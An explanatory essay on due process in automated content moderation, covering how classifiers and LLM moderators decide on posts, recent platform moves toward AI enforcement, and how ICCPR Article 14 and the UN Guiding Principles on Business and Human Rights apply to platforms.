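# Due process in automated content moderation: Article 14 of the ICCPR and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights

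## How do platforms make automated content decisions, and which rights do these touch?

Content moderation means finding and acting on posts, videos and accounts that break the law or a platform's own rules. Large social media companies now automate much of this work. TikTok's report to the European Union for the first half of 2026 lists about 104 million removed uploads, 94.1% of them removed without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026).

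People who lose a post or an account through an automated decision tend to ask for what a court would owe them: a rule they could have known beforehand, reasons, equal treatment, an appeal, and a remedy if the decision was wrong. A court owes them these things because it is part of the state, whereas a platform is a company whose users have accepted terms that let it remove what they post. People disagree about how much of a court's procedure a company should copy, and about which law, if any, requires it to. Automation makes the dispute harder to resolve because a model can classify the same post differently on different occasions.

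### How a post moves through the system

In a hypothetical case, a user posts that a stranger shouted a slur at her brother on a bus. She repeats the slur and says that nobody should have to hear it. The platform's rules forbid slurs as insults but let users quote them to condemn them, so her post is allowed.

Platforms usually first check whether an upload matches images or videos they have already judged, such as known child abuse material or terrorist propaganda. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each judged file and stores it in a bank. It then computes the hash of each new file and looks for the same code, or a very close one, in the bank. This is fast and involves no judgment about meaning, but if a reviewer adds an innocent picture to the bank, the system will take down every copy of it. The post about the bus is new text, so it matches nothing and goes on to the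 next check.

That check is a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule. Engineers train it on posts that human reviewers have labelled, and the platform acts when a score passes a threshold its staff chose. The post scores 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, because the slur raises the score and the condemning words around the slur don't lower it enough.

The meaning of a 0.83 score depends on how well the classifier is calibrated. If it is perfectly calibrated, 83 of every 100 posts with that score break the rule and 17 do not, and this post is one of the 17. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would spare this post, but it would also spare many real insults that score between those values. When the company sets the threshold, it therefore decides how many wrongly flagged posts and how many missed insults to accept, before the user writes anything.

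Newer systems add an LLM moderator. The platform gives a large language model (LLM) a written policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. Because the policy is ordinary text, staff can change the rule by editing a document, whereas a classifier would need new training. The policy can also include the exception for condemnation. The model can return an explanation with its verdict, but a fluent explanation doesn't prove how the model reached that verdict. Platforms can combine the tools, for instance by sending only posts with borderline scores to an LLM or a person. In the example, the platform acts on the classifier's score alone.

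The platform's mildest option is to attach a label or a warning screen. It could also leave the post up but reduce its reach by keeping it out of recommendations. In this case, it removes the post and applies a strike, a mark against the account. Accumulated strikes lead to account disablement, the permanent closing of the account. YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* lists three grounds for termination: repeated violations, a single case of severe abuse, or a channel dedicated to breaking a policy.

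The last stage is notice and appeal. In the notice, or statement of reasons, the platform should explain what it did, which rule and facts it relied on, and how the user can contest the decision. TikTok says it notifies people when it removes their content or accounts, gives the reason and offers an appeal. It says users can also appeal when it makes a post ineligible for recommendation. A person or another model may review the appeal.

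### What the large platforms have announced

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used AI for years to find spam and abuse, while paying contractors such as Accenture for manual review. By May 2025, it was saying that large language models had begun to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. In March 2026, it announced that more advanced AI systems would take over more of its enforcement "over the next few years" and that it would rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). The new systems use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

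In Meta's early tests, the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older tools covered about 80 languages. Meta did not give the underlying error rates, so a 60% cut could mean a fall from 10 mistakes in 100 to 4, or from 1 in 100 to 0.4. The published results cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech, the category under which a quoted slur would be reviewed.

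In a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system had consistently outperformed the existing ones in all tests. The rules would stay the same, users could still appeal, and people would make the final decision on appeals against account disablement. Meta did not explicitly promise that people would make the final decision on appeals against the removal of a single post, which is the situation of the user in the example.

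Meta set up the Oversight Board to review selected moderation decisions and advise the company on policy. The Board describes itself as an independent body of 21 human rights experts (Oversight Board, 2024). Its co-chairs responded to the announcement the following week in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw a real prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages that the older tools served badly. They also said AI could spare reviewers some of the most harmful material. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that they can be biased or hallucinate (produce confident output with no basis). They questioned whether safeguards could keep up with a fast-moving crisis, and worried about language models "effectively deciding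 what speech should stay" without human rights necessarily at their core. They asked Meta to publish the results of its testing.

In October the Oversight Board opened a wider inquiry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board mentions early access to Meta's LLM-based system and asks the public when cases should go to human reviewers, how appeals should work and how to audit such systems. That access is confidential, so for now outsiders depend largely on Meta's summary figures and on what its employees tell reporters.

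Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said the company was beginning to deploy AI moderation systems, and the pace since then looks quicker than the phrase "the next few years" suggested. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Some staff thought the rollout was too fast and the performance measures were inadequate, but Meta rejected both criticisms. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found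 10% more violations, as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Average performance across all content can improve while performance on irony, quotation or a smaller language gets worse, and only figures broken down by language and type of post would show whether it has. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users whose accounts Meta had closed by mistake often found that their only route of appeal was more AI, which is harder to reconcile with the March promises.

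TikTok has moved far in the same direction without one large announcement. It listed 6,354 human moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest report, a fall of about 41%, though the latest figure is 64 higher than the previous one. It cut trust and safety jobs again in July 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) cites a spokesperson who spoke of reorganising around key hubs, and the company did not attribute the cuts to AI. By TikTok's own count, reported by Social Media Today, 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". If the same rate held for the automated removals in its next EU report, the other 2.4% would be about 2.3 million posts in six months.

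YouTube also uses a mix of automated systems and human reviewers to decide what breaks its rules. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Time that the company would expand AI enforcement despite creators' objections to channel closures, Search Engine Journal reported. Each closed channel gets one appeal, and PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* describes one creator who said that YouTube had rejected his within five minutes. In November 2025 the company said it had looked again at hundreds of complaints on social media and reversed only a handful of the closures. YouTube conducted that review itself, and Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns* notes that the company gave no data on how many closures it overturns on appeal.

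### Due process and procedural justice

Complaints about these systems often use two terms for fairness. One is due process, which means the procedural protections that a decision-maker owes a person before or after deciding against them, such as notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Where the law grants these protections, a person can go to court if an official fails to provide one.

Procedural justice, the broader idea, is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from whether the outcome is right. A judge who acquits an innocent defendant by tossing a coin reaches the right outcome through an unfair procedure. Lawyers use the term to ask whether a procedure has features such as an impartial decision-maker and a chance to answer the case, while psychologists use it for how fair people perceive a procedure to be. In experiments with simulated legal disputes in the 1970s,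 John Thibaut and Laurens Walker found that people thought a procedure fairer when it gave them control over presenting their own side. Tom Tyler later argued from survey evidence that people accept decisions more readily, even unwelcome ones, when they think the authority has listened to them and treated them with respect.

A procedure can seem fair to users but do poorly by legal standards. Meta launched an AI support assistant alongside its enforcement plans. The assistant typically responds in under five seconds and can help users understand why a post was removed and how to appeal. Meta says that most people who gave feedback had a positive experience. This is some evidence about perceived fairness, though only from users who chose to respond. It does not show whether anyone with the power to restore a post reviewed it again.

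### The rights in the Covenant

The main legal text is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty that binds states. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors compliance and publishes authoritative but non-binding interpretations of the treaty's articles, known as general comments. In 2011 the Committee clarified that Article 19, which protects freedom of expression, covers every form of internet-based expression.

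Article 19(3) allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction passes three tests. The *Content moderation and freedom of expression handbook* (2023), by the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, explains each with an example. The first test is legality, which requires a rule to be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. A law against "spreading of rumours" that might affect general wellbeing fails because people cannot tell what it covers. A platform rule would have a similar fault if it banned slurs but the exception for posts condemning them appeared only in an internal manual.

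The restriction must also pursue a legitimate aim, and only these qualify: protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. They do not include protecting a religion from ridicule. A rule against slurs meets this requirement because protecting people from racist abuse falls under the rights of others.

The third test is necessity and proportionality. The expression must have a direct and immediate connection to the interest at stake, and the state must use a milder measure if one would work. Prison for defamation fails this test because an apology, a correction or a civil claim can repair a reputation. The hypothetical removal also fails if platforms are held to this standard. Removing a condemnation of a slur does little for the people the slur targets. If the word itself might distress readers, a warning screen would address that.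 The strike also punishes the user for something the rules allow.

It is less clear whether platforms can be held to this test, since it was written for states. In its handbook, ARTICLE 19 says the test "might also be used" to assess a company's terms and its individual decisions. It accepts that companies may adopt stricter rules than a state could, but says those rules should at least be in line with international norms. This makes it hard to say how much stricter they may be. For example, TikTok bans misogyny as a hateful ideology, a rule that would be too sweeping for a state.

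In April 2022, a Facebook user compared the Russian army in Ukraine to the Nazis and quoted a poem that calls for killing fascists. Meta removed the post. The Oversight Board applied the Rabat Plan of Action, UN guidance on incitement to hatred, which considers the social and political context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and form of the words, how far they spread, and how likely they are to cause harm. The Board read the post as a warning against a cycle of violence and found the removal unnecessary. Most of these factors lie outside the post's text, so a classifier that processes only the text has little information for assessing them.

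Article 2(3) also requires states to ensure an effective remedy for anyone whose Covenant rights have been violated. For the user in the example, that would mean at least restoring the post and cancelling the strike. Article 26 guarantees equality before the law and protection against discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, religion, political opinion and language. The inclusion of language gives legal weight to the complaints about Meta's performance outside English, though the duty again falls primarily on states.

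Two further instruments address companies more directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are 31 non-binding principles on how states and companies should prevent and remedy the harm business does to human rights. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law that places several binding procedural duties on platforms, including a duty to give users a statement of reasons.

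Article 14 of the ICCPR entitles everyone to a fair hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal when they face a criminal charge or when a "suit at law", meaning a non-criminal proceeding, determines their rights and obligations.

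## Does Article 14 of the ICCPR apply to a platform?

Article 14 does not apply directly to a platform's own decisions. It binds states and sets out the guarantees their courts must give people, and a company that removes a post under its own rules is neither a state nor a court. The article can still matter to a user who sues a platform, or whose post was removed because a state required the platform to judge what is illegal. Some writers also treat it as a model for how companies should make moderation decisions. How much it helps a user depends on which guarantee the user needs, because the guarantees cover different kinds of proceedings.

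### What Article 14 guarantees

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007) is the authoritative interpretation of Article 14. The article's broadest guarantee is that everyone is equal before courts and tribunals. This applies to every kind of proceeding before them, and also whenever domestic law gives a judicial body a judicial task. It includes equal access, so a state may not let husbands sue over a couple's property while barring their wives.

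It also includes equality of arms, meaning that both sides have the same procedural rights unless the law draws a distinction on objective and reasonable grounds that causes no unfairness. In civil cases, each side must be able to contest all the other's arguments and evidence. Suppose the user who condemned the slur on the bus took the platform to court, and the company defended the removal by citing the classifier's score of 0.83. She would need a real chance to challenge that score, which might mean finding out how often posts with the same score turn out not to break the platform's rules.

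The Committee adds that similar cases require similar proceedings. For example, a state that sends certain categories of case to special courts must show objective and reasonable grounds for doing so. The rule covers procedure, not results, so two courts can follow the same procedure and disagree about the same facts without breaching it. By analogy, the rule would count against a company that gave some users' appeals to a person and others' to a model for no good reason. If a model removed a post and later allowed an identical one, that would not by itself breach the rule.

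The right to a fair and public hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal is narrower, covering only criminal charges and suits at law. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a sanction can count as criminal because of its purpose, character or severity, even if domestic law calls it something else. This test concerns penalties under state authority, although losing an account can also feel like a punishment. The Committee identifies a suit at law by the nature of the right in question, rather than by the parties or the forum. Disputes over contract, property and torts (civil wrongs such as defamation) qualify, as do some disputes with public authorities, for instance over social security benefits. The right to a tribunal does not apply where domestic law gives the person no entitlement to what they seek, as the Committee held in the case of a civil servant who wanted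 a promotion.

Some of the protections that users ask for appear only in Article 14's paragraphs on criminal cases. Under Article 14(3)(a), the authorities must promptly tell an accused person which law the charge rests on and what facts they allege. A good statement of reasons for a moderation decision would contain similar information, but Article 14(3)(a) gives this right only to people facing a criminal charge.

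Article 14 is also a weak basis for a right to appeal against the removal of a post. The right of access to a court in Article 14(1) covers only the first hearing, and the right to review by a higher tribunal in Article 14(5) belongs to people convicted of a crime. The UN Human Rights Committee expressly excludes suits at law from Article 14(5), so someone who loses a contract case has no right under Article 14 to appeal. Where Article 14(5) does apply, the higher court must examine the evidence as well as the law, though it need not hold a full retrial, and the convicted person must have access to a reasoned, written judgment.

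Outside criminal appeals, a court's duty to give reasons comes from the rule that judgments must be public. Even after a closed hearing, the court must publish its essential findings, evidence and legal reasoning, except in cases involving the interests of juveniles, matrimonial disputes or the guardianship of children. But this duty falls on courts, and it serves public scrutiny as much as the losing party.

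The Human Rights Committee reads Article 14 as guaranteeing "procedural equality and fairness only", so a user could receive every protection in the article and still lose a case she should have won. The Committee leaves the assessment of facts and evidence to national courts unless that assessment was clearly arbitrary or amounted to a manifest error or denial of justice.

### Why the article does not bind a platform directly

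The Covenant's obligations bind states and "do not, as such, have direct horizontal effect", according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004). This means that one private party can't rely on the treaty against another, so a user can't claim under international law that a platform itself violated Article 14.

A platform also lacks the features of a tribunal. The UN Human Rights Committee defines a tribunal as a body established by law that is independent of the executive and the legislature, or that has judicial independence when it decides legal matters in judicial proceedings. Its judges must not improperly favour one party, and they must appear impartial to a reasonable observer. When a company reviews its own removal of content, it judges a dispute to which it is a party. The Oversight Board is further removed from Meta's daily business, but it was created by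 Meta rather than by statute.

A company's appeal system probably does not have to meet Article 14's standards just because a user's contractual rights are at stake in it. A supporter of direct application could point out that the Committee defines a suit at law by the right at stake, regardless of the forum. But that definition identifies which disputes a court must be able to hear. The Committee requires a tribunal to determine the dispute "at least at one stage of the proceedings", so other bodies can decide first without being treated as courts, as long as the person can then reach a tribunal.

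States still have duties concerning what companies do. In General Comment 31, the UN Human Rights Committee explains that states must protect people against private acts that would impair Covenant rights, in so far as those rights can apply between private parties. A state can violate the Covenant if it fails to take appropriate measures, or to exercise due diligence, to prevent or redress such harm. The Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) repeats the duty for freedom of expression. Neither document specifies how much protection a state owes someone whose post a platform has removed. For Article 14, the most obvious protection a state can provide is a court that will hear that person's case.

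### A user's claim in court

The user accepted the platform's terms when she opened her account, and in many legal systems those terms form a contract. If she claims that the company broke it, Article 14 applies to the dispute directly rather than by analogy, because the UN Human Rights Committee counts contract disputes as suits at law. The state must then give her access to a tribunal that respects equality of arms.

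A user's case is weakest on whether she has a legal right to enforce. If the terms let the company remove any post for any reason, and domestic law upholds such terms, she may have no right for a court to determine, and Article 14 does not create one. If consumer law, a duty of good faith or a statute such as the DSA limits what the company may do, she has a right to enforce, and the guarantee of a hearing becomes valuable. Much therefore depends on national law and how national courts read platform contracts, as later cases show.

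A state may limit access to its courts only if the limit is based on domestic legislation, has a legitimate aim and doesn't destroy the essence of the right. The UN Human Rights Committee also considers practical barriers. Court fees can raise an issue under Article 14 if they prevent people from suing, and a rigid rule that the loser pays the winner's costs can deter people from defending their Covenant rights. The Committee generally encourages, but doesn't require, states to offer free legal aid in civil cases to people who can't afford it. Costs and legal aid matter in a dispute over one post because a lawsuit could easily cost more than the user might recover.

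General Comment 32 does not deal with arbitration clauses or terms that send users to a court in another country. A user could argue that such terms frustrate her access to a court in practice. The company would answer that she agreed to them, and the General Comment does not settle how far a state must override that agreement.

### When a state orders or delegates a removal

The legal position is different when a state authority orders a platform to take down a post. The state is then restricting expression and must satisfy Article 19(3), whichever company carries out the order. Article 14 also applies if the case involves a criminal charge or a suit at law.

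Delegation is harder to classify. A state can order platforms to remove illegal content and leave them to decide which posts are illegal, as Germany did with its Network Enforcement Act of 2017. The Act required large platforms to remove content that appeared "manifestly illegal" within 24 hours of an alert, according to the digital rights group EFF. In its 2021 review of Germany, the UN Human Rights Committee expressed concern that the Act made companies responsible for removals without judicial oversight, which limited access to redress when people disputed the nature of the content. It said Germany should consider revising the Act to provide for judicial oversight and access to redress.

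This comes close to a complaint that companies were doing a court's work without a court's safeguards, but the Committee raised it under Article 19 and did not cite Article 14. That suggests the Committee thought Article 19 fitted best. It doesn't prove that Article 14 is irrelevant, since such reviews are brief and the Committee does not list every article that might apply.

The UN Human Rights Committee's comments on customary and religious courts are the most useful source for arguing that Article 14 applies when a state delegates judicial tasks to platforms. Where a state recognises such courts or entrusts them with judicial tasks, the Committee says their judgments can be binding only if the courts are limited to minor civil and criminal matters, their proceedings meet the basic requirements of a fair trial, and state courts validate the judgments. The parties must also be able to challenge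 the judgments in a procedure that satisfies Article 14. By analogy, a state that makes platforms judge whether speech is illegal should at least let the speaker take that question to a court. The comparison is imperfect because the state does not recognise a platform's removal of a post as a binding judgment, and the speaker remains free to publish the post elsewhere.

An older case about a private gatekeeper supports a similar conclusion on different grounds. Canada's Parliament let a private association of journalists control access to its press facilities. The association refused full membership to one publisher, the Speaker of the House of Commons declined to intervene, and the courts could not review the matter. In 1999 the Committee found a violation of Article 19. It held that the accreditation criteria should be specific, fair and reasonable, that their application should be transparent,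 and that the publisher should have been able to complain to a competent body. These are due process requirements, which the Committee derived from freedom of expression and the right to a remedy. Because the case involved publicly funded facilities inside a parliament, it is more relevant to platforms that carry out a state's instructions than to those enforcing their own rules.

Informal pressure can make the state's role hard to prove. Susan Benesch's *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020), an essay on adapting human rights law to social media, raises concerns about "shadow censorship," in which officials privately press companies to take down posts and avoid the legal channels that would give the speaker some protection. If the platform told the user only that her post broke its rules, she would not know that she might have a claim against the state.

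### Article 14 as a standard for companies

When a company removes content on its own initiative, under its own rules, Article 14 can serve only as a standard by analogy. The analogy rests on the Guiding Principles, which refer companies to the International Bill of Rights. That group of texts includes the ICCPR, so the rights in Article 14 are among those that companies should respect.

Under the Guiding Principles, respecting a right means not infringing it, and it isn't obvious that a company infringes the right to a fair trial by running a poor appeals system. A company would more clearly infringe it by destroying evidence or intimidating a witness. To derive a requirement for court-like procedures inside a company from the Guiding Principles, one has to argue that private power over speech now resembles public power closely enough to deserve similar controls.

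*But Facebook's Not a Country* makes that argument. Benesch writes that no other private business in the history of human rights law has gained so much of the regulatory power that normally belongs to states. She also warns that the Covenant needs interpretation before companies can use it. For example, a state may legitimately restrict speech on national security grounds, but she thinks a company should not do so on its own judgment. She discusses Articles 19 (expression) and 20 (war propaganda and incitement) but not Article 14.

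A similar exercise for Article 14 would give uneven results, with the guarantees that need no judge transferring most easily. A company could let users see and answer the evidence against them, publish reasoned decisions with the names removed, and keep the staff who review appeals separate from those who made the original decisions. It could not make itself an independent tribunal established by law, and public oral hearings for each removed post are hard to imagine.

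### The argument from Articles 14 and 19 together

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct attempt to apply Article 14 to automated moderation. It starts from the Guiding Principles, under which businesses should identify, prevent and mitigate human rights abuses, and takes the right to due process from Article 14(1). It then reads Articles 14 and 19 together as requiring any restriction of a fundamental right to be "impartial, fair, and prescribed by law", which it takes to include remedies through grievance mechanisms and transparent, accountable processes.

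They derive technical requirements from these legal ones. Moderation must be explainable, accountable and rule-based. They define an accountable model as one that people can understand, challenge, scrutinise and revise, so accountability requires more than an explanation. They conclude that moderation models can fail these requirements, because in their experiment equally accurate models trained from different random seeds disagreed about many of the same posts. They compare this to a judge who flips a coin, and consider the procedure unjust even when the outcome is legally correct.

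The requirement of rules, which comes from the legality test in Article 19, has the best support. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a law that restricts expression must be public and precise, must guide officials on what they may restrict, and may not give them unfettered discretion.

Whether a company's terms can count as "law" at all is less certain. *But Facebook’s Not a Country* argues that they can if they are accessible and precise, because the Committee speaks of a "norm" that meets these conditions. The Committee requires a norm to meet them to count as law, but it does not suggest that every norm that does so qualifies. It also rules out restrictions based on traditional, religious or other customary law. Treating platform rules as law is a sensible adaptation for companies, but it goes further than the Committee did.

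The words "impartial" and "fair" come from Article 14, where they describe tribunals and hearings. The UN Human Rights Committee connects the article with substantive rights such as free expression. It describes a case in which the authorities left criminal defamation charges against a journalist pending for years. The delay breached Article 14, and the resulting uncertainty and intimidation unduly restricted his right to free expression under Article 19. That case arose from a state prosecution, and the Committee discusses Article 14's role in supporting other rights in the context of criminal charges and suits at law. Gomez and colleagues extend that role to decisions made outside any court.

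"Explainable" can mean two things. In law, explaining a decision means justifying it, for example by identifying the rule a post broke and the words that broke it. In machine learning, it usually means describing how a model produced its output. A company could give a sound legal reason for a removal without knowing how its classifier calculated the score, and tracing the calculation might not reveal any good reason for the removal. Article 19 supports a demand for justification, but it doesn't clearly require an account of the model's internal workings unless a user needs one to contest the evidence.

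Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that human rights law applies mainly to states, but argue that companies are still bound directly or indirectly, through international frameworks or laws such as the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. This is right where those statutes apply, but then it is the statutes that bind the companies. They also note that their use of "arbitrariness" may not match its legal meaning. Their joint reading of Article 14 and the Guiding Principles is best understood as a proposal for what companies should do, with firm support for clear rules and weaker support for treating a model's decision like a court's.

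### Firmer sources for reasons, appeals and consistency

Other articles of the ICCPR often provide a stronger legal basis for a given protection than Article 14 does. Article 19(3) is the strongest basis for a right to be given reasons. A state that restricts expression must show its legal basis and explain, in the UN Human Rights Committee's words, "in specific and individualized fashion" what threat it is responding to and why its action is necessary and proportionate. Under this standard, a notice about the bus post could not merely cite "hate speech". It would have to explain what harm the post threatened and why a warning screen would not be enough.

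For appeals and remedies, Article 2(3) is broader than Article 14(5), because it does not depend on a criminal conviction. States must provide accessible and effective remedies for violations of Covenant rights, and independent and impartial bodies must investigate allegations promptly and thoroughly. The UN Human Rights Committee says that reparation can include restitution, public apologies and changes to laws and practices, and that a state may have to order interim measures while a violation continues. For speech about an election or a protest, an interim order could matter more than a favourable ruling months later. Article 2(3) does not require an appeal inside the company, though, because a state could satisfy it with a court or regulator that works quickly enough.

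Article 26, on equality before the law, is the better source for a requirement of consistency. In 2001 the Committee considered the case of a man whom Ireland had tried in a special court without a jury, at the prosecutor's discretion. The prosecutor did not have to give reasons, and the courts could rarely review the choice. The Committee found a violation of Article 26 because Ireland had not shown reasonable and objective grounds for treating him differently from others accused of similar crimes. It saw no need to decide whether Ireland had also violated his right to equality before the courts under Article 14, although five members thought it had. Unexplained differences in treatment can therefore breach the Covenant even when nobody proves bias against a particular group.

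Despite the finding, the Irish courts refused to quash his conviction, partly because they held that Ireland's constitutional duty to respect international law concerned its relations with other states, according to The Irish Times' *Man fails in bid to quash conviction related to kidnap of bank chief*. A Covenant right may therefore need national legislation before a court will enforce it, even against a state.

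Article 26 also has limits when applied to moderation. Gomez and colleagues call any algorithm discriminatory if it leads to more or fewer restrictions on one individual or group than on others. That definition is too broad, since a perfectly accurate system would restrict people who post insults more than people who don't. The Irish case depended on whether the state had reasonable and objective grounds for the difference in treatment. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to prevent discrimination by private companies in fields that affect "basic aspects of ordinary life such as work or housing". Social media might belong on that list, especially for people who earn a living there, but the Committee did not name it.

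In the table below, "by analogy" means that the Covenant itself places no obligation on the company.

| What the user asks for | Firmest source in the Covenant | What Article 14 offers | How it can reach a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules she could have known | Article 19(3): public, precise rules that limit discretion | Little: "established by law" describes the tribunal | Through a state-ordered removal; otherwise by analogy |
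| Reasons | Article 19(3): an individual justification for each restriction | Public, reasoned judgments; notice of criminal charges | By analogy; in the EU, the DSA requires a statement of reasons |
| A chance to answer the evidence | Article 14(1): equality of arms | The main source | In court if she sues; otherwise by analogy |
| An independent decision-maker | Article 14(1) for court cases; Article 2(3) for alleged violations of rights | The main source for court cases | Through a court or another outside body |
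| Equal and consistent treatment | Article 26: reasonable and objective grounds for differences | Equality before courts; similar proceedings for similar cases | Through state protection against private discrimination, with its reach to social media unsettled |
| An appeal | Article 2(3): a competent body to hear the complaint | Review of criminal convictions only | Through remedies the state provides; by analogy for the company's own appeals |
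| A remedy | Article 2(3): restitution, compensation and prevention | Compensation for some wrongful convictions | Through national law; otherwise by analogy |

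## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of a platform?

The ICCPR applies to a platform's own decisions mainly through the state, whereas the Guiding Principles address companies directly. A platform that follows the Principles finds out whom its moderation harms, prevents that harm where it can, and helps to remedy the harm it causes. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) states that it creates no new obligations under international law.

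### The three pillars

The first pillar, Principles 1 to 10, is states' duty to protect people against abuse by companies, much like the duty the UN Human Rights Committee finds in the ICCPR. The second pillar, Principles 11 to 24, is companies' responsibility to respect human rights. The third, Principles 25 to 31, concerns remedy, which states provide through courts and regulators, and companies provide through their own complaint procedures.

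The second pillar contains most of the principles relevant to moderation. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility applies wherever a company operates, in addition to any duties under national law, so a platform has the same responsibility in a country with no law on moderation as it has in the EU. Good works elsewhere don't offset a failure to respect rights, so a platform that funds press freedom projects still has to deal with the journalists' posts it wrongly removes.

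Under Principle 12, a platform's responsibility to respect human rights covers all internationally recognised rights, including those in the ICCPR. The commentary to Principle 13 includes omissions as well as actions in a company's activities, so a platform can fail by leaving a threat online as well as by removing a lawful post. Principle 14 applies the responsibility to companies of every size, though a small forum can use simpler procedures than Meta unless the harm it does is severe.

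Under Principle 15, a company should have a public policy commitment, a human rights due diligence process, and a way to remedy the harm it causes or contributes to. Under Principle 16, senior management should approve the commitment, and the company should build it into daily operations. The commentary mentions staff incentives. A platform that promised to protect expression but paid bonuses only for catching more violations would contradict its own policy.

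Principles 17 to 21 cover due diligence. They ask a company to assess its effects on people's rights, act on what it finds, track whether the action worked, and report publicly. Many companies already manage risk, but usually they mean risk to themselves. A platform that wrongly silences a few thousand speakers of a small language may lose almost no revenue, so ordinary risk management could miss the problem.

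### Severity, and three ways of being involved

Because no large platform can fix every fault at once, Principle 24 allows it to set priorities, starting with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Under the United Nations commentary, severity depends on a harm's "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning how grave it is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be fully undone.

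Removing the post about the bus is mild by these measures if the platform restores it within the hour. The same mistake made 100,000 times has a much wider scope. Restoring a post that tells voters their polling station has moved repairs very little once the polls have closed. Evidence of war crimes can be harder still to recover. *But Facebook's Not a Country* reports that by 2020 YouTube had taken down over 340,000 of the 1.7 million videos collected by the Syrian Archive, a project that documents human rights abuses. Only the person who had posted a video could appeal, and some of those people were in prison or dead.

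A company judges the severity of a harm relative to the other harms it has identified, and no formula combines the parts of severity into a score. Two honest teams could therefore rank the same list differently, but a team that ranked a common, minor error above a rare, grave one would at least have to explain why.

A company's responsibility also depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it without contributing. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who drafted the Principles, stressed these differences in a letter on supply chains (Ruggie, 2016).

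| Involvement | Example | What the company should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A platform's system wrongly removes a post | Stop the harm and prevent more | Yes |
| Contributes to it | A platform's recommendations spread a call to violence that others act on | Stop contributing, and use its influence to reduce what remains | Yes |
| Is directly linked to it | A supplier mistreats the workers who label its training data | Use its influence over the supplier, or try to gain some; if that fails, consider leaving | No, though it may help |

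The line between contribution and linkage decides whether a company owes a remedy, so companies have a reason to describe themselves as merely linked.

### A worked case: buying an LLM moderator

Suppose the platform that removed the post about the bus wants to replace its classifier with an LLM moderator bought from another company. The closest official guidance is *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts that reports to the Human Rights Council. The report covers states and companies that buy and use AI without developing it.

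The work should begin before anyone signs a contract, because the terms can raise or lower the risk. The Working Group recommends that buyers write human rights requirements into their tenders and demand documents that help explain the system's output. Where the risk to rights is high, it would put transparency about the algorithm ahead of the supplier's trade secrets. In this case, the platform should ask in which languages the supplier has tested the model and how often it misclassifies quotations as insults. The platform should also secure the right to run its own tests and to receive advance notice of updates, since a new version may classify old posts differently.

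The next step is the assessment under Principle 18, which aims to identify "specific impacts on specific people", most of which a single accuracy figure would hide. People who post have a right to expression, and a missed insult can harm the rights of the person insulted. Privacy is also relevant because users' posts will now pass through another company's model.

Suppose the platform checks a million posts each month that break no rule, 950,000 in widely used languages and 50,000 in a smaller one. The old classifier wrongly removes 1% of each group, or 10,000 posts in total. In tests, the LLM wrongly removes 0.8% of the first group (7,600 posts) and 2.4% of the second (1,200), or 8,800 in total. Wrongful removals fall by 12% overall, but they rise from 500 to 1,200 for speakers of the smaller language. Under the commentary to Principle 18, companies should pay special attention to groups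 at heightened risk, so a platform that had looked only at the total would not have done its due diligence.

The platform should also consult the people who stand to lose, in a language they use, including speakers of the smaller language, groups that are frequent targets of slurs, and activists who document abuse. The activists have particular reason to worry. *Human Rights Defenders and Digital Space*, published by the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders on 31 March 2026, found that platforms were contributing to the silencing of defenders, partly through faulty moderation. If direct consultation is impossible, the platform can turn to independent experts. It should also talk to its human reviewers, who know where the old system fails and whose jobs may change or end under the new one.

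These groups will not all want the same threshold. People who receive abuse may ask for a lower one, while people who quote abuse to condemn it may ask for a higher one. In a 2022 report, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) advised technology companies to avoid creating one harm while preventing another, and to draw on the experience of human rights experts where rights compete. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the platform to choose the threshold.

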